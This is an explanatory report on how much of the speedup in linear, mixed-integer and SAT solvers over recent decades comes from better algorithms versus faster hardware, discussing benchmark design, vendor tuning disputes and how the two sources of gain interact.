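The team could cover about twenty years at most, because the old programs failed to run on one of its newer systems and no current solver runs on a 32-bit PC from 2001. IBM, FICO and MOSEK supplied their old releases. The main test machine was a PC with an eight-core Intel i7-9700K processor and 64 gigabytes of memory.

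### Timing the hardware

To measure the hardware speedup, the team found a working PC with an 870 MHz Pentium III. It first solved 33 LPs on this PC and the new one, using the barrier method of CPLEX 7 without crossover. The new PC was 21 times faster on average, and between 16 and 47 times faster on individual models.

Simplex and barrier make different demands on a computer, so the team also tested network simplex, a specialized form of the simplex method for sending goods through a network at the lowest cost. CPLEX's network code had apparently not changed in twenty years, because versions 7.0 and 12.10 took exactly the same number of steps on all 16 models. Koch's slides for *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* give the average times:

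| Computer | CPLEX version | Average time | Hardware speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium III | 7.0 | 1,146 seconds | 1 |
| i7, otherwise idle | 7.0 | 55.6 seconds | 20.6 |
| i7, otherwise idle | 12.10 | 55.8 seconds | 20.5 |
| i7, all cores busy | 12.10 | 121 seconds | 9.5 |

The two versions took almost the same time on the idle i7, so twenty years of better compilers made almost no difference to this code. A higher clock speed explains only part of the gain. The i7 runs at 3.6 GHz, or up to 4.7 GHz when only one core is working, which is at most 5.4 times the Pentium's clock speed. The remaining factor of almost four must come from more work per clock cycle and faster memory.

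The last row shows how much the result depends on what else the computer is doing. When the team kept the machine busy with a benchmark that constantly moves data to and from memory, the hardware speedup on the three slowest models fell from 22 to 7. If the average hardware speedup were 9.5 instead of 20, the log share of algorithms would rise from 42% to 49% for LP and from 57% to 63% for MIP.

Even the higher figure is one five-hundredth of the 10,000-fold speedup implied by the popular version of Moore's law. Much of the progress in processors came from extra cores, which CPLEX 7 and the network code could not use. Bixby's estimate of 1,600 for 1988 to 2004 may not be as far off, because individual processors improved much faster in those years.

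Neither hardware test included a MIP, so the total of 1,000 assumes that new hardware speeds up MIP solvers by the same factor of 20. The team did time nine MIPs with old software on the Pentium III and new software on the i7, which gives the total speedup directly. Six of them were:

| Model | Total speedup | Old time | New time | Old nodes | New nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neos1171737 | 43,725 | 116,745 seconds | 2.67 seconds | 28,354 | 1 |
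| bell5 | 13,700 | 411 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 687,056 | 915 |
| cap6000 | 2,680 | 268 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 16,768 | 1 |
| air05 | 209 | 440 seconds | 2.11 seconds | 1,961 | 2,189 |
| mas76 | 57 | 198 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 467,454 | 192,719 |
| nw04 | 33 | 54 seconds | 1.62 seconds | 131 | 24 |

The geometric mean speedup across all nine models is about 565. This is the same order of magnitude as 1,000, but the models were hand-picked and their results vary too much to confirm that average. The largest speedups came on models whose search tree shrank to almost nothing. On air05 the tree grew slightly, so the whole speedup came from processing each node about 230 times faster.

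A real solver can be much slower than the virtual best solver. On the model mas76, the slowest new solver needed 45 seconds on one thread, 13 times as long as the best. A user with only that solver would have seen a 4.4-fold speedup over the old software on the old PC, about the ratio of the two machines' clock speeds.

### The models that both generations solved

The 60 LPs came mostly from Mittelmann's benchmarks and from the relaxations of MIPLIB 2017 models. The researchers added three large models from their own work on energy systems, so that the set would include some hard LPs that no solver developer had seen. The 339 MIPs came from the 2003, 2010 and 2017 editions of MIPLIB. They left out 12 MIPs that the new solvers could not finish in six hours, 3 that had numerical problems and 19 that were too easy to time accurately.

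The old and new solvers both solved 56 of the LPs and 105 of the MIPs within 24 hours. The speedup factors of 9 for LPs and 50 for MIPs are shifted geometric means over these models. The new solvers took less than three minutes on every model that the old ones solved within 24 hours.

Some of the team's choices lower the factor of 50. The team counted any time under one second as one second, which hides some of the speedup on models that are now trivial. On cap6000, for example, the old software would have needed about 13 seconds on the i7 if the hardware speedup was 20. The new software needed 0.1 seconds, so the true algorithmic speedup would be about 130, but the recorded one would be 13. The team also required the old solvers to finish within a day, which favours models on which those solvers were lucky and makes the solvers look better than they were.

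For LP, speed is a fairly complete measure of progress because, given enough time and memory, the old solvers could solve every LP in the test set that the new ones could. However, very large problems such as zib03, with 29 million variables, were beyond the computers of 2001. The researchers saw little theoretical progress in LP and attributed the gain to better presolve, parallel barrier methods and linear algebra that exploits sparsity better. This fits Bixby's account of a standstill in the basic algorithms after 2004.

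### The models that only new solvers could solve

For MIP, the factor of 50 leaves out most of the progress. The old solvers could not finish 149 of the 240 benchmark models in MIPLIB 2017, or 62%, in 24 hours on the modern PC. (The researchers also give the number as 156, but only 149 matches the 62%.) The new virtual solver finished these 149 in a geometric mean of 104 seconds, and finished 123 of them in less than ten minutes each. This did not depend on picking the right product, since all three new solvers finished 105 of the 149 within six hours, and only 12 could be solved by just one of them.

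Faster hardware alone would have helped little. Raising the old solvers' time limit from 2 hours to 24 let them solve only 14 more models. That twelvefold increase is about 3.6 doublings, most of the 4.3 doublings in hardware speed over the twenty years. The researchers describe a typical history in which better algorithms first make a model solvable, algorithms and hardware then both make it faster to solve, and once it is easy, any further gains come mostly from hardware.

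The 62% depends heavily on how the MIPLIB committee chose the models. It admitted a model to the 2017 benchmark set only if at least one solver of the time could solve it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. These rules exclude models that neither generation can solve and most of those that both solve instantly, which leaves a high proportion of models that only the new solvers can solve.

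MIPLIB 2003 provides a check, because its compilers chose the models when the old solvers were current. The new solvers could not finish nine of its 60 models in six hours. When Koch's team published, five of the models remained unsolved by any method. For one of these, t1717, runs on 103,680 processor cores had found better solutions but no proof of optimality. For another, dano3mip, the best known solution had an objective value of 665.6, while the relaxation showed only that the minimum was at least 576.2.

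### Why one combined score would mislead

It is tempting to combine the speedup on models that both generations solved with the failures of the old solvers. The usual way is to record each unsolved model at the time limit, or at some multiple of it as a penalty. The team tried several combinations on the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set:

| Time recorded for an unsolved model | 1-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
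|---|---|---|
| The limit itself | 37 | 335 |
| 10 times the limit | 226 | 1,647 |
| 100 times the limit | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The solvers and models are the same throughout, but the largest calculated speedup is 220 times the smallest. The old solvers failed on roughly two-thirds of the models, so the result depends mainly on the time a tester assigns to a failure. In a geometric mean, multiplying two-thirds of the old times by 10 multiplies the average by 10^(2/3), about 4.6. The actual scores in the 24-hour column rise by a factor of 4.9 at each step.

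It is largely a coincidence that the score of 37 is close to the speedup of 50 on models that both generations solved, though the researchers call the score reasonable because of this closeness. With a one-hour limit, a model that the old solvers never finish and the new ones solve in 104 seconds has a recorded speedup of 3,600 / 104, or about 35. A 24-hour limit raises that to about 830. If 149 models had a speedup of 830 and the other 91 had one of 50, the average would be about 290, which accounts for most of the score of 335.

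Koch's team therefore reported a speedup of 50 on models that both generations of solvers could solve, and reported separately that 62% of the models were solved only by the new generation. It rejected 830 as an estimate of the speedup on that 62%. The number is still a valid lower bound on their average speedup, because the old solvers would have needed at least a day for each model, but how much longer they would have needed is unknown. For the same reason, the tenfold penalty in Gurobi's published tests of its own versions makes its totals hard to compare with the factor of 50. The penalty raised the scores of Koch's team five- or sixfold, although it would add less in a comparison where the old version failed less often.

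### Model choice, settings and tuning

The researchers point out two biases that are hard to remove from any test collection. People rarely submit a model that a solver handled at the first attempt, so collections contain too many difficult ones. People also learn to write models that current solvers can manage, so collections contain too few of the kinds that nobody can yet solve.

The team ran both generations of solvers with default settings, which probably favours the new ones because vendors have become better at choosing defaults. An expert could have made the old solvers faster by adjusting their settings by hand, but might have sped up the new ones too, since they have more settings to adjust.

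Tuning by the developers is a greater concern. They had worked on the MIPLIB 2010 and 2017 models for years by the time of the test, while the old solvers predate both collections. The researchers concede that this "clearly benefits the newer solvers" and may exaggerate progress, but their results offer some reassurance. Developers had used MIPLIB 2010 as their main benchmark for most of a decade, whereas MIPLIB 2017 came out only in late 2018, shortly before the new releases. If tuning explained much of the gain, the speedups should be larger on the 2010 models, but the researchers found no significant difference.

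Mittelmann has looked for tuning more directly. He keeps 16 of the 65 LPs in his benchmarks secret. In his test of finding an optimal corner, a solver called XOPT took 4.2 times as long as COPT on the 49 public models, but 6.6 times as long on all 65. XOPT may have been tuned to the public models, or the secret ones may suit it less well.

His MIP results are more suspicious. OptVerse lost its lead over COPT when he put the MIPLIB models in a new random order. In results he published in 2026, OptVerse took 48% longer in the new order and solved 210 models instead of 218, while COPT and the three other solvers in both tests took between 9% and 24% less time, perhaps partly because of newer releases. A new order should not slow one solver this much while the others get faster, unless its developers had tuned it to the old order. Chance is a possible but less likely explanation, because the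 results are averaged over 240 models.

The choice of models had already caused a public dispute in 2018. At that year's conference of INFORMS, the main American society for operations research, Gurobi advertised that it was 2.69 times faster than CPLEX and 5.51 times faster than Xpress in Mittelmann's benchmark. According to Mittelmann, Gurobi based the claim on 99 selected models, although he had used all 240. Gurobi apologized on the last day, but IBM and FICO had Mittelmann remove their results. His *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* records that Gurobi's results later returned, then disappeared for good in August 2024. Gurobi explained that many of the test sets were too small and that the administrators lacked the time and resources to detect over-tuning.

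### The same models in a different order

MIP solving times are erratic partly because a solver often has to choose between options that look equally good. The order of the constraints or tiny rounding differences can decide which one it picks.

Koch's team tested whether solvers had become less sensitive to the order of constraints and variables since 2001. For each MIP that both generations could solve, the team created ten versions with the constraints and variables in random order, and ran every solver on each version for up to two hours. For each version, it recorded the smallest number of nodes that any solver of each generation needed. It then scored how much this number varied among the ten versions, with zero meaning no variation.

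| | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.138 | 0.093 |
| New, one thread | 0.070 | 0.058 |
| New, eight threads | 0.114 | 0.069 |

On one thread, the new solvers varied about half as much as the old. Part of this drop probably comes from the scoring, which took the smallest node count from three new MIP solvers but only two old ones. The smallest of three counts tends to vary less than the smallest of two. The team also added 100 to every node count so that a change from one node to two would not look large. This hides most of the variation in small trees, which are more common with the new solvers. With eight threads, much of the improvement in the mean disappeared, because running in parallel makes the search less predictable.

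## Whether other algorithms show the same split

Koch's team found a roughly even split between algorithms and hardware for both LP and MIP. That could be a peculiarity of these solvers, or it could be common among programs that many people have spent decades improving. The closest relatives of MIP solvers are SAT solvers, which decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. One such formula is

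(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c).

This formula is satisfiable, because it is true when a and c are true and b is false. Each bracket is a clause, and each clause translates into a linear constraint on yes-or-no variables. The first becomes a + b ≥ 1, and the second becomes (1 − a) + c ≥ 1. A SAT problem is therefore a MIP with nothing to maximize, although SAT solvers search for the answer differently from MIP solvers. Engineers use SAT solvers to look for errors in chip designs and software.

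### New SAT solvers on a 1999 computer

Bixby estimated, but did not test, whether new software on an old machine would beat old software on a new one. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested this for SAT solvers in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They took the idea from Sebastian Stiller's thought experiment about MIP.

The old machine had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor from 1999. The new one, from 2019, had two 3.0 GHz Xeon Silver 4112 processors. Every solver attempted the same 200 formulas from SAT competitions in 2009 and 2012, with limits of 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory per formula. The table shows how many formulas each solver solved.

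| Solver | Year | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| **Any of the three old solvers** | | **87** | **124** |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |
| **Any of the three new solvers** | | **124** | **198** |

The new solvers on the old machine together solved 124 formulas, as did the old solvers on the new machine. The new solvers averaged 94 formulas each, slightly more than the old solvers' 80.

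The tie means that replacing the software helped about as much as replacing the machine, which is an even split on a log scale. This is true only for these formulas and this time limit, and the two groups may not have solved the same 124 formulas. Either change alone raised the total by 37, from 87 to 124, while both together raised it by 111, more than the sum of the separate gains. Only two formulas were left unsolved, so the test was too easy to show the full effect of combining the changes.

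The new machine helped some solvers much more than others, with siege solving 56 more formulas on it and Grasp only 3 more. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, was the best solver on the new machine but the worst of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that tuning to modern hardware was part of the reason.

Tuning may have helped the new solvers, because developers had often used this collection to adjust their programs. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence that tuning was not the main reason for the progress. Biere and his coauthors ran 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022 on identical machines, using six sets of competition problems. Newer solvers generally solved more problems in every set, including the one from 2002, which recent developers are unlikely to have used for tuning. The coauthors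 acknowledge that they all have a stake in the SAT competitions, as organizers or entrants, so they had an interest in showing progress.

### What if the race had started earlier?

The tie depends heavily on which solvers represent the past. All three of the old solvers already used clause learning, the most important advance in the field's recent history. Earlier solvers set variables one at a time, worked out the consequences, and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. Suppose a solver has set ten variables and then finds that setting a to true leads to a contradiction, whatever their values. Without clause learning, it may reach the same contradiction under each of the 1,024 settings of those ten variables. Clause learning lets it trace the contradiction to a and add the clause "not a" to the formula, so it never sets a to true again.

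Fichte and colleagues also tested Satz, from 1998, and SATO, from 2000, but left them out of the comparison. Even on the 2019 machine, Satz solved only 9 formulas and SATO 19. If these two had represented the old software, better software would have mattered far more than better hardware, because they would have solved at most 28 formulas between them, against 124 for the new solvers on the 1999 machine.

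Solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth allow a cleaner comparison, because he wrote them all in the same style and without special hardware tricks. His solver without learning solved only 4 formulas on the new machine, while his solver with learning solved 31 on the old one. Adding a preprocessor, which simplifies the formula before the search much as presolve does in a MIP solver, raised the total for the solver without learning to 45 and left the other at 31. The new hardware then seems to help more than learning does, but only with the preprocessor, which is itself an algorithmic improvement.

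### Grace's six domains

Several years before the SAT race, Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested running historical algorithms on modern hardware to separate algorithmic progress from hardware progress, but she relied mainly on existing records in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). She wanted to know how quickly AI might improve once progress depended on better algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* covered SAT, game playing, factoring, physics simulations, operations research (which includes MIP) and machine learning.

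| Area | Rate of progress | Contribution of algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | about 10% less solving time a year | nearly all, as hardware changed little |
| Chess | about 50 rating points a year | about half |
| Go | about one handicap stone a year | about half |
| Factoring | 5.5 more digits a year | unclear |
| Physics simulations | exponential | about half |
| MIP | speed doubled every year | all, as hardware was fixed |
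| Machine learning | diminishing gains in accuracy | not estimated |

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware. If the gains are measured in doublings, algorithms account for between a third and a half of the total.

This range is a rough judgement. A 10% annual reduction in SAT solving time doubles speed only every 6.6 years, less than a quarter of the rate in the popular version of Moore's law. But her tables show solving time falling by 19% a year on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. Over twenty years, that rate would produce a speedup of about 75, not far from the factor of 50 that Koch's team measured for MIP.

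Speedups were largest for the hardest SAT problems, as they were for the hardest MIPs. Solving time fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second, 14% for those that had taken 1 to 100 seconds and 24% for slower ones. Luck may explain part of this pattern, as it may for the hard MIPs.

Grace's MIP figure is not an independent check on the solver record, because it comes from Bixby's comparisons of successive CPLEX releases. If software doubles in speed every year and hardware every 18 months, the algorithmic gain is 150% of the hardware gain, which is also above the range Grace herself gives.

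She warns that MIP attracted attention because it had improved so much, and her SAT data show how strong this selection can be. João Marques-Silva, a developer of Grasp, had compiled a list of formulas to illustrate the field's rapid progress. The solving time for one of them fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.01 seconds in 2001, a speedup of about 180,000-fold, though it is unclear what hardware he used. Competition results are more trustworthy because the organizers choose the problems before anyone knows how much progress the entrants have made.

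The same problem affects the figures for physics simulations, which a report used to argue for investment in large-scale simulation. For simulations of how tiny magnets interact, the report attributes three orders of magnitude of speedup between 1970 and 1995 to faster computers and seven to better algorithms, which gives algorithms a log share of 70%.

Gains in factoring are hard to divide between algorithms and hardware for a different reason. The largest number anyone had factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to more than 220 by 2010, but the computing time spent on a record also grew about ten-thousandfold after 1990. Grace did not know how large a number the old methods could have factored with that much computing, and so could not isolate the contribution of better algorithms.

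### Textbook algorithms

All of Grace's domains had records or competitions that made progress visible. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, looked for a sample that did not depend on such records. They objected that PCAST had generalized about algorithms in many areas from linear solvers alone, which might not be representative.

They identified 11 subfields of computer science from the courses at 20 leading universities. For each subfield, they looked for one textbook per decade since the 1960s, which gave them 57 books. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into a family, and included a family if a textbook author considered it important enough to discuss. They then traced the history of the resulting 113 families through more than 1,100 research papers.

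They did not time any programs. Instead they used each algorithm's asymptotic running time, which describes how the number of operations grows with the size of the input, n, in the worst case. An algorithm that needs ½(n² + n) operations counts as n², because constant multipliers and smaller terms matter little to the rate of growth. The improvement from one algorithm to another is

improvement = old operations / new operations,

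and the yearly rate over t years is the improvement raised to the power 1/t, minus 1.

For example, an improvement from n² to n is a factor of 1,000 when n is 1,000 and a factor of a million when n is a million. Over 40 years, this is 19% a year in the first case and 41% in the second. The table compares this example with Sherry and Thompson's results for 110 families. Their hardware baseline is the average improvement on SPECInt, a standard processor benchmark, between 1978 and 2017.

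| Input size | Example: n² to n in 40 years | Median family | Families that beat hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 19% a year | 6% a year | 18% |
| 1 million | 41% a year | 15% a year | 30% |
| 1 billion | 68% a year | 28% a year | 43% |

Hardware therefore beat most families even at a billion items. The median family overtook it only at about a trillion.

Improvement varied widely around the median. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even for large inputs. Some may already have had the best possible algorithm, while others may have remained intractable or attracted little research. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a problem that had needed exponential time became solvable in polynomial time. One such problem is arranging a search tree to minimize the average lookup time. The obvious method takes exponential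 time, but in 1971 Knuth published one that takes about n² operations (not n³, as Sherry and Thompson state). For 100 items, an algorithm that needs 2ⁿ operations would take about 10³⁰, while Knuth's needs about 10,000, a difference too large for any plausible improvement in hardware to make up.

PCAST claimed that algorithmic gains had "vastly exceeded" hardware gains in many areas. Sherry and Thompson's evidence clearly supports this for about one in seven algorithm families.

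Even this may overstate the contribution of algorithms, because the starting point for each family is the first published method, which is often crude. Ulf Grenander's first method for finding the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, in 1977, needed n³ operations for a list of n numbers. By 1982, better methods had reduced this to n², then n log n, and finally n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold improvement in five years. But the first method would have needed 10¹⁸ operations, which would take a computer performing a billion a second more than 30 years, so hardly anyone would have used it at that size. Bixby's LP record starts from a much stronger baseline, since the simplex method was already 41 years old in 1988.

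Solvers also improved more steadily than textbook algorithm families, becoming faster with nearly every release. The textbook families averaged only 1.44 improvements each after their first algorithm, so their yearly rates spread one or two large jumps over decades.

### Counting operations and timing programs

Sherry and Thompson's method can miss nearly all the progress in MIP solvers. Branch and bound takes exponential time in the worst case, and so does a modern solver with presolve, cutting planes and heuristics. Sherry and Thompson record no effective improvement when an algorithm family moves from one exponential algorithm to another, because large inputs remain intractable either way. That is reasonable for worst cases, but the models that companies solve are rarely worst cases. In the tests by Koch's team, the new solvers finished 149 MIPLIB models that the old ones could not solve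 in a day, an improvement that would not appear in a count of worst-case operations.

Sherry and Thompson's criteria would also exclude much of the progress in LP. Steepest-edge pricing saves a lot of time on practical models without giving the simplex method a better worst-case guarantee. Methods that skip zeros in the linear algebra work only because real models are mostly zeros, and Sherry and Thompson generally exclude improvements that apply only to such special cases. They also exclude approximate methods, savings in memory, and parallel programs that divide the same work among more processors.

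Conversely, timing solvers can miss advances that appear in operation counts. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method solves LPs in polynomial time. The simplex method, with the usual pricing rules, does not do so in the worst case. Measured in operations, this was the kind of advance that transformed Sherry and Thompson's top 14% of algorithm families. But the ellipsoid method was far slower than simplex on practical models, so a comparison of commercial solvers would show no gain from it.

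Better theoretical running times usually mean fewer operations, at least at large sizes. For 65% of the families, Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the number of steps with the constant multipliers included, and the improvements were nearly the same as without them. Exceptions include the Coppersmith–Winograd method for multiplying matrices, published in 1990, whose constant is so large that they knew of no program that uses it. The families whose step counts they could not reconstruct may include more cases like this.

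Timed tests also tend to understate gains on large inputs, because the speedup can't be calculated unless the old program finishes. Most tests are therefore limited to problems the old program could solve in a reasonable time. If a new method's advantage grows with problem size, it is smallest on these problems. Bixby's month-long run of the planning model was an exception.

### Where solvers fall in the distribution

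Expressed as yearly rates, the main solver results are:

| Solver record | Algorithmic speedup | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| LP, 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 66% |
| MIP, 1991–2007, chained | 29,530 | 90% |
| MIP, 1991–2007, direct | 67.9 | 30% |
| LP, 2001–2020 | 9 | 12% |
| MIP, 2001–2020 | 50 | 23% |

Most models in these tests had between a few thousand and a few million nonzero coefficients. For inputs of that size, the median textbook algorithm family improved by roughly 6% to 15% a year. MIP solvers improved faster than that in every test. LP solvers improved much faster until 2004, but within that range afterwards. The highest solver rate, 90% a year, is far below the 1,000% a year of the most improved families. The comparison is loose because the solver rates come from measured times and the textbook rates from theory, but it places solvers in the upper half of the distribution, below the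 extreme top.

The split for LP and MIP solvers looks less unusual when compared with other programs that people have timed or ranked in competitions. Between 2001 and 2020, the algorithmic gain, measured in doublings, was about 73% of the hardware gain for LP and 131% for MIP. The figure was close to 100% in the comparison of old and new SAT solvers, and Grace estimated 50% to 100% for the domains she studied. LP is within her range and MIP is somewhat above it. A roughly even split therefore seems common among heavily used programs with active developers and public benchmarks, but it is a poor guide to algorithms in general, because nearly half of them have hardly improved.

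## Why algorithm and hardware gains do not separate cleanly

Most of the solver records combine a measured algorithmic speedup with an estimated hardware speedup. For example, *1000X MIP Tricks* (Bixby, 2012) multiplies a software speedup of 475,000 by a machine speedup of 2,000 to get about a billion, but gives no source for the 2,000. Only the comparison of solvers from 2001 and 2020 is based on timing the same software on an old computer and a new one.

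| Record | Algorithms | Hardware | Log share of algorithms | Yearly algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LP, planning model, 1988–2003 | 43,500 (measured) | 1,000 (assumed) | 61% | 104% |
| LP, average, 1988–2004 | 3,300 (measured, chained) | 1,600 (estimated) | 52% | 66% |
| LP, average, 2001–2020 | 9 (measured) | 20 (measured) | 42% | 12% |
| MIP, 1991–2007 | 67.9 (measured, direct) | none given | – | 30% |
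| MIP, 1991–2010 | 55,000 (measured, chained) | 1,800 (implied by total) | 59% | 78% |
| MIP, 1991–2012 | 475,000 (measured, chained) | 2,000 (assumed) | 63% | 92% |
| MIP, 1991–2013 | 580,000 (measured, chained) | 320,000 (supercomputers) | 51% | 83% |
| MIP, 1991–2015 | 1.14 million (measured, chained) | 2,850 (implied by Bixby's puzzle) | 64% | 79% |
| MIP, 2001–2020 | 50 (measured, direct) | 20 (measured on LPs) | 57% | 23% |

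The shares differ much less than the speedups behind them, partly because a twofold error in one factor changes a log share by only a few percentage points. The totals are also easy to misquote. Gurobi's *Mathematical Optimization Past, Present and Future Part 2* says LP algorithms became five million times faster between 1988 and 2004, but that is Bixby's total for algorithms and machines together.

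Timing the hardware more carefully would remove only some of the uncertainty. Algorithms and hardware "cannot be easily separated" as sources of progress, according to *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020*, because the speedup from either one can depend on the other.

### Four running times

Let T(a, h) be the time that algorithm a takes on hardware h. A comparison of two algorithms on two machines involves four such times. Suppose they are, in seconds:

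| | Old machine | New machine | Hardware speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| New algorithm | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| **Algorithmic speedup** | 20 | 100 | |

The total speedup is 1,000, but the split between hardware and algorithm depends on which change comes first. If the user buys the new machine first, hardware contributes a factor of 10 and the algorithm a factor of 100, so the algorithm's share of the speedup on a log scale is 67%. If the user installs the new algorithm first, the algorithm contributes a factor of 20 and hardware a factor of 50, so the algorithm's share is 43%.

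The two answers differ by a factor of 5, which is the interaction between algorithm and hardware:

interaction = [T(old, new) × T(new, old)] / [T(old, old) × T(new, new)]

With these times, the interaction is (1,000 × 500) / (10,000 × 10) = 5. The total speedup is then 20 × 10 × 5, where 20 is the new algorithm's gain on the old machine, 10 is the new machine's gain with the old algorithm, and 5 is the extra gain when the user has both. If the interaction were 1, the order of the changes would not matter. A sensible convention, though not the only possible one, is to split the 5 equally, with √5 for each side, which would give algorithms a log share of 55%.

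Testers nearly always count the hardware change first, as Bixby and Koch's team did when they ran old solvers on newer computers. In the example, this order gives an algorithmic speedup of 100 and attributes the whole interaction to algorithms. The reverse order requires running new solvers on old computers, which is often impossible because new solvers use instructions that old processors lack. The comparison of SAT solvers on computers from 1999 and 2019 covered all four combinations of old and new solvers and computers, but it measured the number of formulas solved rather than running times.

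### Was Bixby's puzzle ever run?

Bixby ended his 2015 lecture with a puzzle comparing current software on a 1991 machine with 1991 software on a current machine, and he put the first about 400 times ahead. This comparison is the ratio T(old, new) / T(new, old), where the algorithm is listed first and the machine second. The two entries are diagonally opposite in the table. In the example they are 1,000 and 500 seconds, so the new algorithm on the old machine is twice as fast.

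Someone with only the usual measurements would instead divide the algorithmic speedup on the new machine (100) by the hardware speedup with the old algorithm (10). The result, 10, is 5 times too high because it includes the interaction factor of 5.

Bixby's answer looks like this kind of quotient. He names no model, machine or running time for it. In his 2017 version of the lecture, the software speedup had risen from over 1.1 million to over 1.3 million, while the answer to the puzzle had fallen to about 300. This fits a calculation in which the machine factor grew from about 2,850 to about 4,300. A new experiment could also have produced a lower number, since the "current machine" had improved too, but he would probably have described it.

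The software speedup itself is not very stable. Bixby lowered his figure for the gain from Gurobi 1.0 to 5.0 between 2012 and 2015, and again in 2017, to 9.3.

Testing this directly would require rebuilding a current solver for a 1991 computer and using models small enough to fit in its memory. Newer methods tend to help less on small models, so the true answer would probably be well below 400. The choice of average matters even more. Multiplying the direct speedups of 67.9 for CPLEX and 38.6 for Gurobi gives about 2,600, slightly less than the machine factor of 2,850, which makes the two options roughly equal. Because the time limit makes 67.9 a lower bound, the new software on the old machine is probably still faster, but by an unknown margin.

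### Memory and 64-bit software

A 32-bit program can use at most 4 gigabytes of memory, however much the computer has, and a 64-bit program does not run on a 32-bit processor. A model that needs more than 4 gigabytes in memory can therefore be solved only by a 64-bit solver on a 64-bit computer. With an old solver, an old computer or both, the running time is effectively infinite, so no calculation can divide the gain between software and hardware.

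For LP, Koch's team considers the ability to solve much larger models, thanks to 64-bit computing, more important than the ninefold algorithmic speedup. Bixby's test machine in 1999 had 512 megabytes of memory, and the largest LP it could handle had about 1.7 million variables. By about 2021, the largest LP in the Xpress collection of practical models had more than 200 million variables, and a solver took about an hour and a half to solve it.

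An LP called zib03 shows how algorithmic and hardware progress combine. It has 19.7 million constraints, 29.1 million variables and 104 million nonzero coefficients. When it became public in January 2008, no solver could handle it. Simplex was unsuitable, and barrier needed at least 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people had. In April 2009 Christian Bliek obtained the first solution by running CPLEX with much of the data on disk. The run took 139 days on eight threads, with each barrier step taking 56 hours. Later software solved it in 16.5 hours on a machine with 88 cores and 2 terabytes of memory, and used only a tenth of that memory.

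That is a speedup of about 200 times in ten years. The later run used 88 cores, compared with eight threads in the first, and it had newer software and no disk delays. Timing Bliek's release of CPLEX on the 88-core machine would help separate the hardware gains from the software gains, but Koch's team reports no such run. Neither run included crossover, and the team did not obtain an optimal vertex until 2021.

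### Extra processors

Higher clock speeds make old programs faster without any changes, but extra cores do almost nothing for a program written for one core until developers redesign its algorithm. FICO's *Advances in Algorithms and Hardware Help Speed Optimization* argues that earlier vector and parallel supercomputers would likewise have given the simplex method almost no advantage without new algorithms. If old software cannot use the extra cores and new software can, the interaction is greater than 1, and a test on the newer machine counts the benefit of the cores as algorithmic progress.

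The benefit of additional cores also depends on memory bandwidth. In *Better Hardware for Solving Mathematical Optimization Problems*, Gurobi explains that most of its algorithms are limited by how fast the cores can fetch data from memory. On its older machines, a few busy cores could use all the available bandwidth. With the same solver, a newer AMD processor with more memory bandwidth gained much more from additional cores.

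Better algorithms sometimes make new hardware less useful. Most advances in MIP shrink the search tree, while extra cores mainly let a solver search more of the tree at once. Suppose an old parallel solver takes 8,000 seconds on one core and 1,000 on eight, while a new solver finishes at the root node and takes 80 seconds on either. The algorithmic speedup is 100 on one core but only 12.5 on eight, so the interaction is 12.5/100, or 1/8. A test on eight cores therefore understates the algorithmic speedup on one.

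In the 2001–2020 comparison, Koch's team concludes that hardware and algorithms no longer reinforce each other as well as they once did. Of 339 MIPs, the old solvers finished 2 at the root node and the new ones finished 25. The new solvers took more than half an hour on each of the 13 hardest models, and a single-threaded run was fastest on four of them. On those models, the solvers spend most of their time on one hard LP at the start, which extra cores do little to speed up.

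### Larger models and more experiments

Faster machines also lead people to build larger models, which changes how much an algorithm appears to have improved. Suppose an old method needs n² operations and a new one needs 100n. The new method is 10 times faster on a model of size 1,000 and 1,000 times faster on a model of size 100,000. If the larger model only became practical on a new machine, the hardware has raised the algorithmic speedup from tenfold to a thousandfold without any change to either method. Bixby's much higher LP speedups on very large models suggest that this effect can be strong in practice.

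Algorithm gains also depend on hardware because developers need a lot of computing to find better algorithms. Measuring all four running times would not reveal this connection. Gurobi runs every candidate change to its solver on thousands of models, which keeps hundreds of machines busy nearly all the time. Suppose a test covers 3,000 models that take ten minutes each. On 100 machines it takes five hours, so developers can try one idea during the day and another overnight. If the machines were 20 times slower, each test would take more than four days, and developers would have to try fewer ideas or test them on fewer and smaller models.

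T(new, old) is the time the new algorithm would take on the old machine, but developers might not have found that algorithm if they had only old machines to test ideas on. Some of the measured algorithmic progress is therefore an indirect result of better hardware. The size of this effect is unknown because solver companies do not publish how many ideas they test or reject.

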